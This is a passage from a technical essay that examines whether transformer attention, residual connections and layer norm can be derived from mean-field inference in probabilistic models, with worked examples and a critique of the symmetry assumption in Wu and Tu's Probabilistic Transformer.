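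*Attention that does not Explain Away* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2020) had already derived standard attention from this mixture, as one step towards finding the most likely position of the query. The paper calls this an odd problem because statisticians normally use known data to find the centres, but here the centres are known and the data must be found.

### Reversing the choice

In the Hopfield model, each unknown vector selects one observed vector. Singh and Buckley change only the prior over edges, so that each observed vector selects one of several unknown vectors, called slots. This gives slot attention, a method for grouping parts of an image into objects. The softmax runs over slots, so the slots compete to account for each observation. Singh and Buckley derive their other variants similarly. Block-slot attention combines selections in both directions. In predictive coding networks,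 a neuroscience model of the brain, treating the incoming connections as selection variables produces a softmax over prediction errors.

The first version of their paper claimed that slot attention is exactly equivalent to a step of EM on a Gaussian mixture, but the published version omits this claim. In both versions, the update sums the observations that each slot accounts for, whereas EM would divide that sum by their total weight to get an average. Ding and colleagues include this division. They swap the roles in the mixture, making queries the centres and keys the data, and obtain doubly-normalised attention, which normalises each key's weights over the queries and then each query's weights over the keys. The table adds a second query, $(0,1)$, to the running example.

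| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, query 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Standard, query 2 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| *Total per key* | 0.877 | 0.457 | 0.666 |
| Doubly-normalised, query 1 | 0.468 | 0.389 | 0.143 |
| Doubly-normalised, query 2 | 0.107 | 0.240 | 0.653 |
| *Total per key* | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.796 |

In standard attention, the total weight on a key can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the head then passes on almost nothing from that position. Ding and colleagues call this "explaining away". In graphical models, the term usually means the kind of dependence that arose between $c_0$ and $c_1$ in Frey's example once $z$ was known. They say only that the two effects are related, in that a few keys account for all the queries and leave nothing for the other keys to explain. They prove that under double normalisation with $n$ tokens, every key keeps a total weight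 of at least $1/n$.

In a visual question-answering model with one attention head, most image features received a total attention weight below $10^{-8}$ under standard attention. Double normalisation raised accuracy from 69.14% to 69.70%. When Ding and colleagues had the model learn a mixture of the two schemes, it used double normalisation almost entirely. The gains for BERT-style models were also mostly under one point. In headline generation, where discarding information should help, the learned mixture gave more weight to standard attention. The method does not carry over directly to decoders, because normalising a key over all queries would make each output depend on later tokens.

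### The rest of the block

Singh and Buckley make tentative claims about the other parts of a transformer, without deriving them. A feed-forward block would be attention over fixed, learned keys and values if its nonlinearity were a softmax. The usual nonlinearity is a rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative inputs to zero. They speculate that it corresponds to a prior under which every link is a separate yes-or-no variable, much like the sigmoid selections that Kim and colleagues tested. They read the scaling of the scores by $\sqrt d$ as an adjustment to the strength of the prior relative to the evidence. They also suggest that, because of residual connections, a stack of layers may carry out something like the iterative updates of collapsed inference, with $W_V$ as a learned substitute for the free-energy gradient.

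## Can self-attention be derived from a factor graph?

Singh and Buckley treat the token vectors as known and only the links between them as hidden. Wu and Tu (2023), in *Probabilistic Transformer*, treat both as hidden. They started from dependency parsing, the task of finding the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically, wrote down a CRF for it, and applied mean-field inference. The resulting computation looks very much like self-attention in a transformer encoder. To get there, however, they assume a symmetry that does not have the effect they need, and as a result one of the two kinds of message that mean-field inference requires drops out. (Movellan and Gabbur's mixture model has almost the same name but is unrelated.)

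### The model

The model gives each word $w_i$ in a sentence $w_1,\dots,w_n$ a hidden label $Z_i$ with $d$ possible values, which represents the word's syntactic and perhaps semantic role. It also links each word to one other word, the one it depends on. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked". Linguists call the word depended on the head, but "head" here always means an attention head. To allow several kinds of dependency, the model has $h$ channels that share the same labels. In channel $c$, the selection variable $H_i^{(c)}$ specifies which word $w_i$ depends on.

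A unary potential connects each label to its word, and a ternary potential connects a selection variable to the labels of two words:

$$\phi_u(Z_i=a)=\exp(S_{w_i,a}),\qquad \phi_t(H_i^{(c)},Z_i=a,Z_j=b)=\begin{cases}\exp(T^{(c)}_{ab}) & \text{if } H_i^{(c)}=j,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$S$ is a learned table with one row per vocabulary item, so the unary evidence about a label depends only on the word. The learned matrix $T^{(c)}$ scores label $a$ on the selecting word together with label $b$ on the selected word. Every pair of words has a ternary factor, but the factor has an effect only if one word selects the other, so $H_i^{(c)}$ is a switch of the kind Frey describes.

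Unlike the tree-structured model of Kim and colleagues, this one does not require the selections to form a tree. Given the labels, the selections are therefore independent, and each has a softmax posterior as in the single-head model. Summing them out exactly leaves

$$p(Z\mid w)\propto\prod_i\exp(S_{w_i,Z_i})\prod_c\prod_i\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(T^{(c)}_{Z_i,Z_j}\big).$$

The labels make exact inference difficult because each inner sum involves the labels of all the words. In general, an exact marginal requires a sum over $d^n$ labellings, and Wu and Tu use up to 512 labels, so they use mean-field inference instead.

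### The mean-field updates

Let $Q_i(a)$ be the current belief that word $i$ has label $a$, and $Q_i^c(j)$ the belief that it selects word $j$ in channel $c$.

For a selection variable, only the factor for the selected pair has a non-zero log-potential, so the mean-field update is

$$F_i^c(j)=\sum_{a,b}Q_i(a)\,Q_j(b)\,T^{(c)}_{ab},\qquad Q_i^c(j)=\mathrm{softmax}_{j\neq i}\,F_i^c(j).$$

A label appears in more factors. Besides its unary factor, $Z_i$ is an argument of the factors in which word $i$ selects another word and of those in which another word selects word $i$. Both contribute:

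$$Q_i(a)\propto\exp\Big(S_{w_i,a}+\sum_c\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\underbrace{Q_i^c(j)\sum_bT^{(c)}_{ab}Q_j(b)}_{\text{from words that } i \text{ selects}}+\underbrace{Q_j^c(i)\sum_bT^{(c)}_{ba}Q_j(b)}_{\text{from words that select } i}\Big]\Big).$$

Call the first kind of message outgoing, because it follows the word's own selection, and the second incoming.

For the sentence "the saw broke", with one channel and the labels determiner, noun and verb, suppose the unary scores fix "the" as a determiner and "broke" as a verb, but leave "saw" equally likely to be a noun or a verb. Let $T$ be 2 for a determiner that selects a noun, 1 for a noun that selects a verb, and 0 otherwise. In the first round, "the" has a score of 1 for "saw" and 0 for "broke", so it selects "saw" with probability 0.731. "Saw" has a score of 0 for "the" and 0.5 for "broke", so it selects "broke" with probability 0.622. The outgoing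 message adds $0.622\times1=0.622$ to the noun score of "saw", and the incoming message from "the" adds $0.731\times2=1.462$. The total of 2.084 gives a probability of 0.889 that "saw" is a noun.

Further rounds raise this to 0.920. The exact probability is 0.886, since the formula with the selections summed out gives odds of $\tfrac{e^2+1}{2}\times\tfrac{1+e}{2}=7.80$ in favour of a noun. Mean field is overconfident here for the same reason as in the two-variable example.

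Wu and Tu update the selections first and the labels second, just as an attention layer computes its weights before it averages the values. If both changed together, the labels would first receive messages weighted by uniform selections, so all words would get nearly the same message and their label beliefs would become almost identical. Updating all selections at once is safe because no factor contains two of them. The model also updates all labels at once, but labels do share factors, so it loses the guarantee that the free energy never rises.

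After a fixed number of rounds, the beliefs about each label form a vector that describes the word in context. Wu and Tu skip the last softmax and output the scores instead, which they found to work better. Every step is differentiable, so they can train $S$ and $T$ by gradient descent on any task, as with a transformer.

### From the score matrix to dot-product attention

To compare the two computations, stack the label beliefs into a matrix $P$ with one row per word and one column per label. Let $A_c$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of selection beliefs in channel $c$, with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\bar S$ hold the unary scores of the words. The updates become

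$$F_c=PT_cP^\top,\qquad A_c=\mathrm{softmax}_{\text{rows}}(F_c/\lambda),$$

$$P^{\text{new}}=\mathrm{softmax}_{\text{rows}}\Big(\bar S+\sum_c\big(A_cPT_c^\top+A_c^\top PT_c\big)\Big).$$

The constant $\lambda$ is 1 in ordinary mean-field inference. Each $T_c$ has $d^2$ entries, which is a lot for several hundred labels, so Wu and Tu factor it as $T_c=U_cV_c^\top$, where $U_c$ and $V_c$ have only $r$ columns each. Substituting this into the scores and the outgoing messages gives

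$$F_c=(PU_c)(PV_c)^\top,\qquad A_cPT_c^\top=A_c\,(PV_c)\,U_c^\top.$$

If we call $PU_c$ the queries and $PV_c$ the keys, $A_c$ is the matrix of attention weights. These weights average the rows of $PV_c$, so the keys also serve as the values. $U_c^\top$ then maps the result back to $d$ dimensions. This is scaled dot-product attention, and the sum over channels is multi-head attention.

The same substitution turns the incoming messages into $A_c^\top(PU_c)V_c^\top$. The attention matrix is transposed, the queries serve as values, and $V_c^\top$ is the output matrix. A standard transformer layer has no similar term.

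### Differences inside the attention block

Even without the incoming messages, the derived head is a restricted version of the standard one.

| | Standard encoder head | Derived head |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | Learned separately | Both $U_c$ |
| Key and value matrices | Learned separately | Both $V_c$ |
| Attention to own position | Allowed | Excluded |
| Input at each position | Normalised real vector | Probability vector over labels |
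| Default scaling of scores | Divided by $\sqrt{d_r}$ | Multiplied by $d$ |

The shared matrices are the most important difference, and they result from using a single potential. $T_c$ sets both the probability that one word selects another and what that selection implies about their labels. So a channel in this CRF can't use one feature to decide where to attend and then copy an unrelated feature from that position, as a standard head can.

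Other derivations from an energy function have the same restriction. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) derives attention as a gradient step on an interaction energy, and again the keys share a projection with the values, and the queries with the output. *Energy Transformer* (2023) also has no separate value matrix, and its values are a function of keys and queries. The restriction arises because a score of the form $x_i^\top Tx_j$ has derivative $Tx_j$ with respect to $x_i$, so the matrix that produces the weights must also produce the message.

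The rule against self-selection comes from grammar, since a word cannot depend on itself. The rule has to set the weight to zero, because a score of zero would still receive some weight after the softmax. The energy in *NRGPT* (2025), a GPT-like model whose layers are gradient steps, also omits each token's interaction with itself. In a standard transformer, a position can attend to itself, which adds a transformed copy of its own vector to the residual stream.

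Because the rows of $P$ are probabilities, each query is a weighted average of the rows of $U_c$, and each key is a weighted average of the rows of $V_c$. When the beliefs are spread over $d$ labels, each score averages $d^2$ entries of $T$. If those entries are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the score has variance $\sigma^2/d^2$, so the selections stay nearly uniform. Wu and Tu restore the variance by setting $\lambda=1/d$, which explains the unusual scaling.

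They justify this with a generalisation of mean-field inference in which each entropy term in the free energy has its own weight. Giving the selections' entropy terms a weight of $1/d$ makes their distributions far more concentrated than ordinary mean field would. Multiplying the potentials $T$ by $d$ would also concentrate them, but it would make the messages to the labels $d$ times as strong. The trained model therefore minimises a modified free energy for its CRF, which weakens the claim that its selection weights are approximate posterior probabilities.

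The model encodes word order with a separate pair of matrices, $U$ and $V$, for each distance between two words, up to a cut-off. With the usual cut-off of three words on either side, there are eight pairs per channel. Common relative position encodings for transformers instead add a learned vector to each key and value, which takes fewer parameters and less computation.

Outside the attention block, the basic model has no feed-forward step, although a variant with global topic variables has something similar. The basic model adds the original unary scores in every round instead of using residual connections, but Wu and Tu also describe damped updates that are closer to residual connections. Each round begins with a softmax instead of layer norm, and all rounds share the same parameters.

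### The symmetry step

So far, the derivation gives an attention term and a second term that runs attention backwards. To remove the second term, Wu and Tu assume that every $T_c$ is symmetric. The model then scores a determiner and a noun the same way whichever selects the other, as in undirected dependency parsing. Wu and Tu argue that the selection matrix $A_c$ is then symmetric too, so the incoming messages equal the outgoing ones and the sum is $2\sum_cA_cPT_c^\top$.

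The scores $F_c=PT_cP^\top$ are symmetric if $T_c$ is. But the softmax divides each row by its own total, and these totals generally differ, so symmetric scores do not give a symmetric $A_c$.

Three words are enough to see this. Let the symmetric scores be 2 for words 1 and 2, 0 for words 1 and 3, and 1 for words 2 and 3. Word 1 chooses between scores of 2 and 0, and selects word 2 with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)=0.88$. Word 2 chooses between 2 and 1, so it selects word 1 with probability $e^2/(e^2+e)=0.73$. The whole matrix is

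$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.881&0.119\\0.731&0&0.269\\0.269&0.731&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correct weights on the messages between words are the entries of $A+A^\top$, whereas the simplified formula uses those of $2A$.

| Receiving word | Both terms | Outgoing term doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 1.612 from word 2, 0.388 from word 3 | 1.762 from word 2, 0.238 from word 3 |
| Word 2 | 1.612 from word 1, 1.000 from word 3 | 1.462 from word 1, 0.538 from word 3 |
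| Word 3 | 0.388 from word 1, 1.000 from word 2 | 0.538 from word 1, 1.462 from word 2 |
| *Total per word* | 2.000, 2.612, 1.388 | 2.000, 2.000, 2.000 |

Under the correct update, word 2 receives almost twice as much in total as word 3, because the other words tend to select word 2. The simplified update gives every word the same total.

$A$ would be symmetric if all the rows had the same total before normalisation, but here the totals are 8.39, 10.11 and 3.72. Sinkhorn's algorithm alternately normalises rows and columns until both sum to one, which gives a symmetric matrix when the scores are symmetric. *Sinkformers* (2021) uses it in place of the softmax, and notes that the softmax is its first step. The result isn't the mean-field solution for Wu and Tu's CRF, which has no factor to limit how many words may select the same word, since a verb often has several dependents. With three words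 and no self-selection, the symmetric result has 0.5 in every off-diagonal entry whatever the scores were, because no other symmetric matrix has rows and columns that all sum to one.

The size of the shortcut's error in a real encoder depends on the head. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) shows mathematically, and confirms on several trained models, that bidirectional training pushes the query–key matrices towards symmetry, whereas autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each next token, makes them directional. The assumption about $T_c$ is therefore less artificial for encoders than it may seem. *Sinkformers* found that the column sums of ordinary attention matrices move closer to one during training. If a head had exactly symmetric scores and column sums of exactly one, its weights would be symmetric and the shortcut would be correct. But neither tendency is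 enough on its own, and the tendency towards symmetry does not hold in decoders.

### What the incoming messages carry

In "the saw broke", most of the evidence that "saw" is a noun comes from "the". Because "the" selects "saw", this evidence is in the incoming message. The outgoing message contains only the weaker evidence from "broke". The next table gives the probability that "saw" is a noun after the updates have settled, for the original $T$ and for a symmetric $T$ in which determiner-noun pairs score 2 and noun-verb pairs score 1, in either order.

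| Calculation | Original $T$ | Symmetric $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 0.886 | 0.975 |
| Mean field, both terms | 0.920 | 0.985 |
| Outgoing term doubled | 0.799 | 0.969 |
| Outgoing term only | 0.659 | 0.845 |

With the original $T$, leaving out the incoming messages loses most of the sentence's evidence about the word. Doubling the outgoing term recovers some of the confidence, but it does so by counting the evidence from "broke" twice. With a symmetric $T$, "saw" can itself select "the" and get the evidence through that selection. Doubling then happens to give a value slightly closer to the exact one than full mean field does, because its error partly offsets mean field's overconfidence. A symmetric $T$ therefore makes the shortcut less harmful here, but the shortcut is still not derived from the factor graph.

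A second attention head with the roles of queries and keys swapped would give the missing messages the wrong weights. Each word would attend to the words likely to select it, but the head would normalise over the wrong set. The weight on an incoming message from word $j$ to word $i$ should be $\exp(F_{ji})$ divided by a sum over everything that $j$ might have selected. The second head instead divides by a sum over all the words that might have selected $i$. Its weights therefore add up to one for every word, when they should add up to the expected number of words that select that word. In the three-word example, this number is 1.61 for word 2 and 0.39 for word 3.

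In a decoder, the obstacle is more basic because the causal mask blocks incoming messages, which always come from later tokens. Inference in a joint distribution over all the labels would still require these messages whenever the later tokens are known.

### Whether later work repairs the derivation

Tu's talk slides, also titled *Probabilistic Transformer*, list "symmetric ternary factors" as an assumption of the comparison but do not mention the row normalisation. Two 2026 papers that Tu co-authored leave out the incoming messages. In *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer*, Kuang, Wu and Tu (2026) define an energy in which each word appears both as selector and as selected. Differentiating it with respect to a label belief gives an outgoing and an incoming term, but their update has only the outgoing one, without the factor of two, and they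 do not comment on the difference. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same one-term update in *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling*. They call self-attention plus the feed-forward block "mathematically equivalent" to mean-field inference on the CRF, which is too strong a claim for the CRF as they define it.

The one-term update is correct for a different model, in which each layer treats the previous layer's beliefs as fixed observations and only word $i$'s new label and its selections are hidden. The other words' labels are then data, so no message needs to go back to them, and mean field gives exactly the outgoing term, once. This is close to Singh and Buckley's reading, with a hidden label added for the receiving word. The drawback is that each word in each layer has its own small inference problem, so the layers no longer do repeated inference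 on one joint distribution over the sentence.

Energy-based derivations offer the same choice. Give each token its own energy, minus the logarithm of a sum over the tokens it may attend to:

$$e_i=-\ln\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(x_i^\top Tx_j),\qquad -\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,Tx_j.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ are the softmax weights, and the gradient step is attention with shared matrices. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) gives this calculation for NRGPT. Differentiating the total $\sum_ke_k$ instead adds $\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ji}T^\top x_j$, because $x_i$ also appears as a key in the other tokens' energies. This extra term is again the incoming message. Standard attention is therefore closer to descent on a separate objective for each token than to descent on a single shared objective.

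### The 2023 experiments

Wu and Tu compared their model with ordinary transformers on three kinds of task and a syntactic test. In masked language modelling, the models predicted hidden words, which made up 30% of the text. The text came from the Penn Treebank (PTB) and about 40,000 sentences (a million tokens) of BLLIP, a larger corpus of newspaper text. In sequence labelling, the models tagged parts of speech in PTB and in an English corpus from Universal Dependencies, and named entities in CoNLL-2003. In classification, they labelled the sentiment of film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using two classes (SST-2) or five (SST-5). The syntactic test, COGS, measures whether a network can interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures.

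They tuned both models by random search on each task except COGS, where they took the transformer's settings from earlier work and chose matching ones for their own model. The results are averages over five runs.

| Task | Measure | Transformer | Probabilistic transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words, PTB | Perplexity (lower is better) | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Masked words, BLLIP | Perplexity (lower is better) | 101.9 | 123.2 |
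| Part of speech, PTB | Accuracy, % | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Part of speech, Universal Dependencies | Accuracy, % | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Named entities, CoNLL-2003 | F1 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment, SST-2 | Accuracy, % | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Sentiment, SST-5 | Accuracy, % | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Syntactic test, COGS | Whole sentences correct, % | 82.1 | 84.6 |

On most tasks, the best probabilistic transformer had between a fifth and a half as many parameters as the best transformer, and its labelling and classification results are good for its size. Its lead on COGS is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across runs, which was about two points for each model. The probabilistic transformer was clearly worse at masked language modelling, the task closest to how encoders are normally trained, with a perplexity 8% higher on PTB and 21% higher on BLLIP.

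These scores provide little evidence for or against the symmetry argument. Wu and Tu introduce the assumption only for the comparison with transformers, and the model they define for training has both kinds of message. Their best configuration for tagging the Universal Dependencies corpus did not factor $T$, so it had no separate queries and keys. On SST-2, the best configuration ran a single round of inference. The experiments do show that a CRF with a few rounds of approximate inference can be a usable text encoder at this scale.

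Wu and Tu also looked at which words the model selected after training on PTB. In the sentence they show, almost all the selection probabilities were close to one. They take this as a sign of strong compatibility between the labels, but setting $\lambda=1/d$ probably contributes too, since it sharpens the selections. The model linked "she" and "said", but most of its links did not match the dependencies a linguist would draw, so training on masked words did not make the selection variables represent the grammatical relations that motivated the model.

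Wu and Tu report that the model fell further behind transformers on larger data, doing significantly worse in preliminary experiments on masked language modelling. They put its limit at roughly 100,000 training sentences and suspect that the missing feed-forward block is the cause. The model was also about three times slower than transformers on this task, despite having fewer parameters, because of the way it encodes distance.

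Kuang and colleagues have since trained the variant with topic variables at sizes up to 0.4 billion parameters. They tuned the settings on a model of 17 million parameters and used a scaling rule to transfer them to the larger ones. After one pass through MiniPile, a text collection for small-scale pretraining, these models predicted masked words better than BERT models with the same number of parameters, but worse than the Universal Transformer, which also reuses one set of parameters at every layer. Kuang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage over BERT to this reuse, which allows more computation for the same parameter count. Their model can't use FlashAttention, a fast implementation of standard attention, so it trains much more slowly. The comparison with BERT shows that the approach can scale further than it seemed to in 2023, but it doesn't show that the probabilistic structure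 itself improves prediction.

Wu and Tu warn against using their model directly to interpret or modify transformers. For example, their model uses one matrix for both keys and values, and making an ordinary transformer do the same may lower its performance on some tasks. They call this shared matrix $U$ in the warning, but it is $V$ in the derivation. If a trained transformer relies on having separate matrices, its heads are computing something that this CRF cannot express, even where their attention weights look like beliefs about which word depends on which.

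## What do residual connections, normalisation and depth correspond to?

Wu and Tu's CRF recomputes each word's scores in every round, whereas a transformer adds each layer's output to its residual stream. If the stream holds log-potentials, this difference determines whether the layers refine an estimate or only make its scores larger.

### Recomputing and adding up

In the two-variable example, let $a_i$ be the score of variable $i$, which is half its log-odds, so that its mean is $m_i=\tanh a_i$. Both rules start from the unary term, $a_i=\theta_i$, and send the same messages, but they use them differently:

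$$\text{recomputed:}\quad a_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j,\qquad\qquad \text{running total:}\quad a_i\leftarrow a_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j.$$

The table gives the means of $s_1$ and $s_2$ when both variables update at once, as all positions do in a transformer layer. The last column shows the effect of a fix discussed below.

| Round | Recomputed | Running total | Damped by half |
|---|---|---|---|
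| 0 | 0.462, 0 | 0.462, 0 | 0.462, 0 |
| 1 | 0.462, 0.227 | 0.462, 0.227 | 0.462, 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.547, 0.227 | 0.547, 0.432 | 0.484, 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.547, 0.267 | 0.680, 0.626 | 0.506, 0.205 |
| Limit | 0.563, 0.274 | 1, 1 | 0.563, 0.274 |
| *Exact* | 0.462, 0.214 | 0.462, 0.214 | 0.462, 0.214 |

After three rounds, the running total for $s_2$ is $0.231+0.231+0.273=0.735$. The three terms are versions of one message, all derived from the same field on $s_1$. With more rounds, both variables approach certainty, although the evidence never changes.

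This error is separate from the echo in mean-field inference. Belief propagation has no echo and sends $s_2$ the correct message, 0.217, but adding that message three times would still give a mean of 0.572 instead of 0.214.

For weak evidence we can count the copies exactly, because $\tanh a$ is then close to $a$. With $J$ for the matrix of couplings, $N$ rounds give

$$\text{recomputed:}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{N}J^k\theta,\qquad\qquad \text{running total:}\quad (I+J)^N\theta=\sum_{k=0}^{N}\binom Nk J^k\theta.$$

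The power $k$ is the number of links that the evidence has crossed. Recomputation counts each path once, but a running total over twelve identical layers counts evidence from a direct neighbour 12 times and evidence from two links away 66 times.

The length of the residual stream in real architectures behaves similarly. *Loop-$\mu$P* (2026) compares a looped transformer, which applies one 12-layer stack $N$ times, with a chain of independently initialised stacks. Before training, the looped model's stream keeps a stable length only if each block's output is multiplied by $1/N$. For independent stacks, multiplying by one over the square root of their number is enough. Repeated blocks add vectors that point in similar directions, so their lengths add up, while the outputs of independent random blocks partly cancel. The weights are random, so there is no evidence to overcount, but the same alignment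 makes a running total overcount when the vectors are scores.

### What a layer would have to add

The derivative of the mean-field free energy with respect to $m_i$ is $a_i-\theta_i-\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j$. A partial step against it changes the score by

$$a_i\leftarrow a_i+\eta\Big(\theta_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-a_i\Big).$$

With $\eta=1$ this is recomputation. The running total includes the messages but not the terms $\theta_i-a_i$, which stop the score from growing once it matches the evidence. A residual connection is therefore compatible with mean-field inference if some block subtracts the right share of the stream. A block can do this in several ways, each with different requirements for the layer.

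| Repair | What the blocks must add to the stream | What the stream must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Increments | Latest messages minus the previous round's messages | Scores and the previous messages |
| Damped scores | $\eta$ × (unary scores + latest messages − current scores) | Current and unary scores |
| Entropic Frank–Wolfe | $\alpha$ × (softmax of new scores − current probabilities) | Probabilities and unary scores |
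| Divided messages | Latest messages divided by $N$ | Scores, with $N$ fixed in advance |

Adding only the change in each message gives exactly the same result as recomputing. In the example, $s_2$ would receive 0.231, then 0, then 0.042, which total 0.273, its recomputed score in round three. A head that attends to its own position, or a feed-forward block, could subtract the old message, which is in the position's own vector. But in a pre-norm layer each block reads a normalised copy of that vector, and normalisation rescales the old message by a factor that varies from token to token. The block would have to undo this rescaling to cancel the old message exactly.

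Wu and Tu compare damping to a residual connection. They replace the label scores with an equal-weight average of the old and new scores, and leave the selections undamped. A residual connection adds the two terms without halving them. The new score in their formula also includes the unary term, whereas an attention block adds only messages. They found that neither damping nor partial steps on the probabilities improved their results significantly.

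Damping is used because simultaneous updates can fail to settle. For example, if the two variables have no fields and a coupling of −1.5, and both means start at 0.1, undamped updates eventually switch both means between +0.859 and −0.859. Damping by half makes this oscillation die out. Baqué, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2015) show in *Principled Parallel Mean-Field Inference for Discrete Random Fields* that averaging log-scores amounts to minimising the free energy with a penalty, of weight $d$, on the divergence from the previous beliefs. The resulting step is $\eta=1/(1+d)$, and they prove convergence if $d$ exceeds $L$, the largest rate at which the gradient of the expected energy can change.

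For our two variables, $L=2|J|$. With the original coupling of 0.5, the proof covers step sizes below one half, so Wu and Tu's step size would fall exactly on the boundary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the undamped updates in the table also converge. Wu and Tu's CRF has factors with three variables, so a bound for it would need its own derivation.

Averaging probabilities instead of scores gives a different algorithm, which Baqué and colleagues regarded as a heuristic without a formal guarantee. Lê-Huu and Alahari (2021) provide a guarantee in *Regularized Frank-Wolfe for Dense CRFs*. Their entropic Frank–Wolfe method computes new probabilities $p$ by a softmax at temperature $\lambda$, then moves the current probabilities $q$ part of the way towards them, $q\leftarrow q+\alpha(p-q)$. Simultaneous mean field is the case $\lambda=\alpha=1$. By their theorem, the method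 converges to a stationary point with a constant step $\alpha<2\lambda/(\lambda+L)$, which in the original example allows any step below 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, three rounds give means of 0.505 and 0.204, almost the same as damped scores.

When Lê-Huu and Alahari applied these methods to image segmentation, better minimisation improved predictions little. On one benchmark, entropic Frank–Wolfe with $\lambda=0.3$ reached far lower energy than mean field, but its overlap with the correct regions was 83.48%, compared with 83.45% for mean field. After joint training with the underlying image network, mean field scored 84.87% and entropic Frank–Wolfe 84.50%.

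The simplest fix is to divide each message by the number of rounds, the same factor that *Loop-$\mu$P* uses. In the example, three rounds with a third of the coupling give means of 0.492 and 0.229, which are closer to the exact values than the mean-field limit is. But running the same layers for six rounds would again count the evidence about twice, so the model now depends on the number of layers. Distant evidence also loses weight, and over three rounds, evidence from two links away gets a third of the weight that recomputation gives it, while evidence from three links away gets 1/27.

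### Do residual layers learn increments?

A trained network might satisfy one of these conditions even if nobody imposed it. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argue that successive residual blocks refine estimates of the same features instead of computing new ones. They formalise this by requiring every block's estimate to be correct on average over the data, which implies that the increments average zero.

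They tested the idea on a 50-layer image network, using 5,000 validation images. The vector size stays constant within each of the network's four stages. In the first three stages, the average estimation error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth, the blocks underestimated the final values.

Greff and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by others that removed or reordered layers. Removing any one layer from an ordinary 15-layer image network raised its error to about 90%, chance level for ten classes. Removing one from a residual network usually did little harm, and the error of a 110-layer residual network rose only gradually as more of its layers were shuffled. The residual network results would be surprising if each layer depended on a completely new representation from the one before.

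None of this rules out repeated counting. Suppose the field on $s_1$ in our example is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. By symmetry, the increments of the running total then average exactly zero, and the total gets closer to its final value every round. The total would pass a test for zero-mean increments and shrinking errors even though it includes the same evidence three times. To detect the fault, one would have to compare the final confidence with a known posterior.

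The older highway networks are closer to Frank–Wolfe. A highway layer outputs $T\cdot H(x)+(1-T)\cdot x$, where $H(x)$ is a new estimate and the learned gate $T$ lies between 0 and 1. Greff and colleagues derive this formula as the best linear combination of two unbiased estimates. A residual layer can compute the same output by learning $F(x)=T\cdot(H(x)-x)$, but its architecture does not enforce the subtraction.

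### Layer norm in place of softmax

Adding a constant to every score changes neither the softmax output nor the layer norm output. Multiplying every score by a positive factor also leaves the layer norm output unchanged, but it changes how confident the softmax distribution is. The table leaves out layer norm's learned rescaling.

| Scores for three labels | Softmax | Layer norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
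| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

With two labels and scores $(a,-a)$, layer norm returns $(1,-1)$ for every positive $a$. In the example, $s_1$ would then send $s_2$ a message of 0.5 however weak its own evidence, and the mean of $s_2$ would be 0.462 instead of 0.214. A wide vector can preserve more information about confidence if some entries keep a fixed size, because the network can recover confidence from the ratio of the label scores to those entries. But the network has to learn this encoding, whereas softmax provides it automatically.

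Other parts of the derivation also fail without probabilities. The mean-field message $\sum_bT_{ab}Q_j(b)$ is an average of log-potentials, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With arbitrary real numbers in place of $Q_j$, the weighted sum has no such limit. The free energy contains the entropy of the beliefs, which is undefined for a vector with negative entries. The softmax that Wu and Tu compare to pre-norm layer normalisation resembles it only in its place in the computation.

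Layer norm's output doesn't depend on the scale of its input, which helps with the running total. In a post-norm layer, normalising $x+F(x)$ gives the same result as normalising $\tfrac12(x+F(x))$. The layer therefore damps the update by half, as Wu and Tu suggest, provided that the block writes a complete new score, including the unary term, on the same scale as the old one. In their own model a softmax follows, and the factor of a half changes its output, as the table shows.

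In a pre-norm transformer, the stream after $t$ blocks is a sum of $t+1$ terms, and normalising it is the same as normalising their average. If every block added a complete score, each new one would enter the average with weight $1/(t+1)$, so the steps would shrink with depth. If the blocks add only messages, the token's own evidence has weight $1/(t+1)$ in the average, which shrinks with depth. Wu and Tu avoid this by adding the unary scores again in every round. They suggest this may make more sense than a residual connection when a task depends strongly on the original word.

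### When attention and feed-forward steps lower one energy

A step that improves matters for the attention block may undo the work of the feed-forward block, and vice versa. In *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (2022), Yang, Huang and Wipf ask whether both can descend a single energy. For attention they use

$$E_1(Y)=-\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\|y_i-y_j\|^2\big)+\tfrac12\sum_i\|y_i\|^2,$$

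which is low when token vectors are close together and short. They replace this energy with a convex upper bound that touches it at the current vectors, and take a gradient step on the bound. The step is

$$y_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,y_i+\alpha\,\frac{\sum_j\beta_j\exp(y_i\cdot y_j)\,y_j}{\sum_j\beta_j\exp(y_i\cdot y_j)},\qquad \beta_j=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\|y_j\|^2\big),$$

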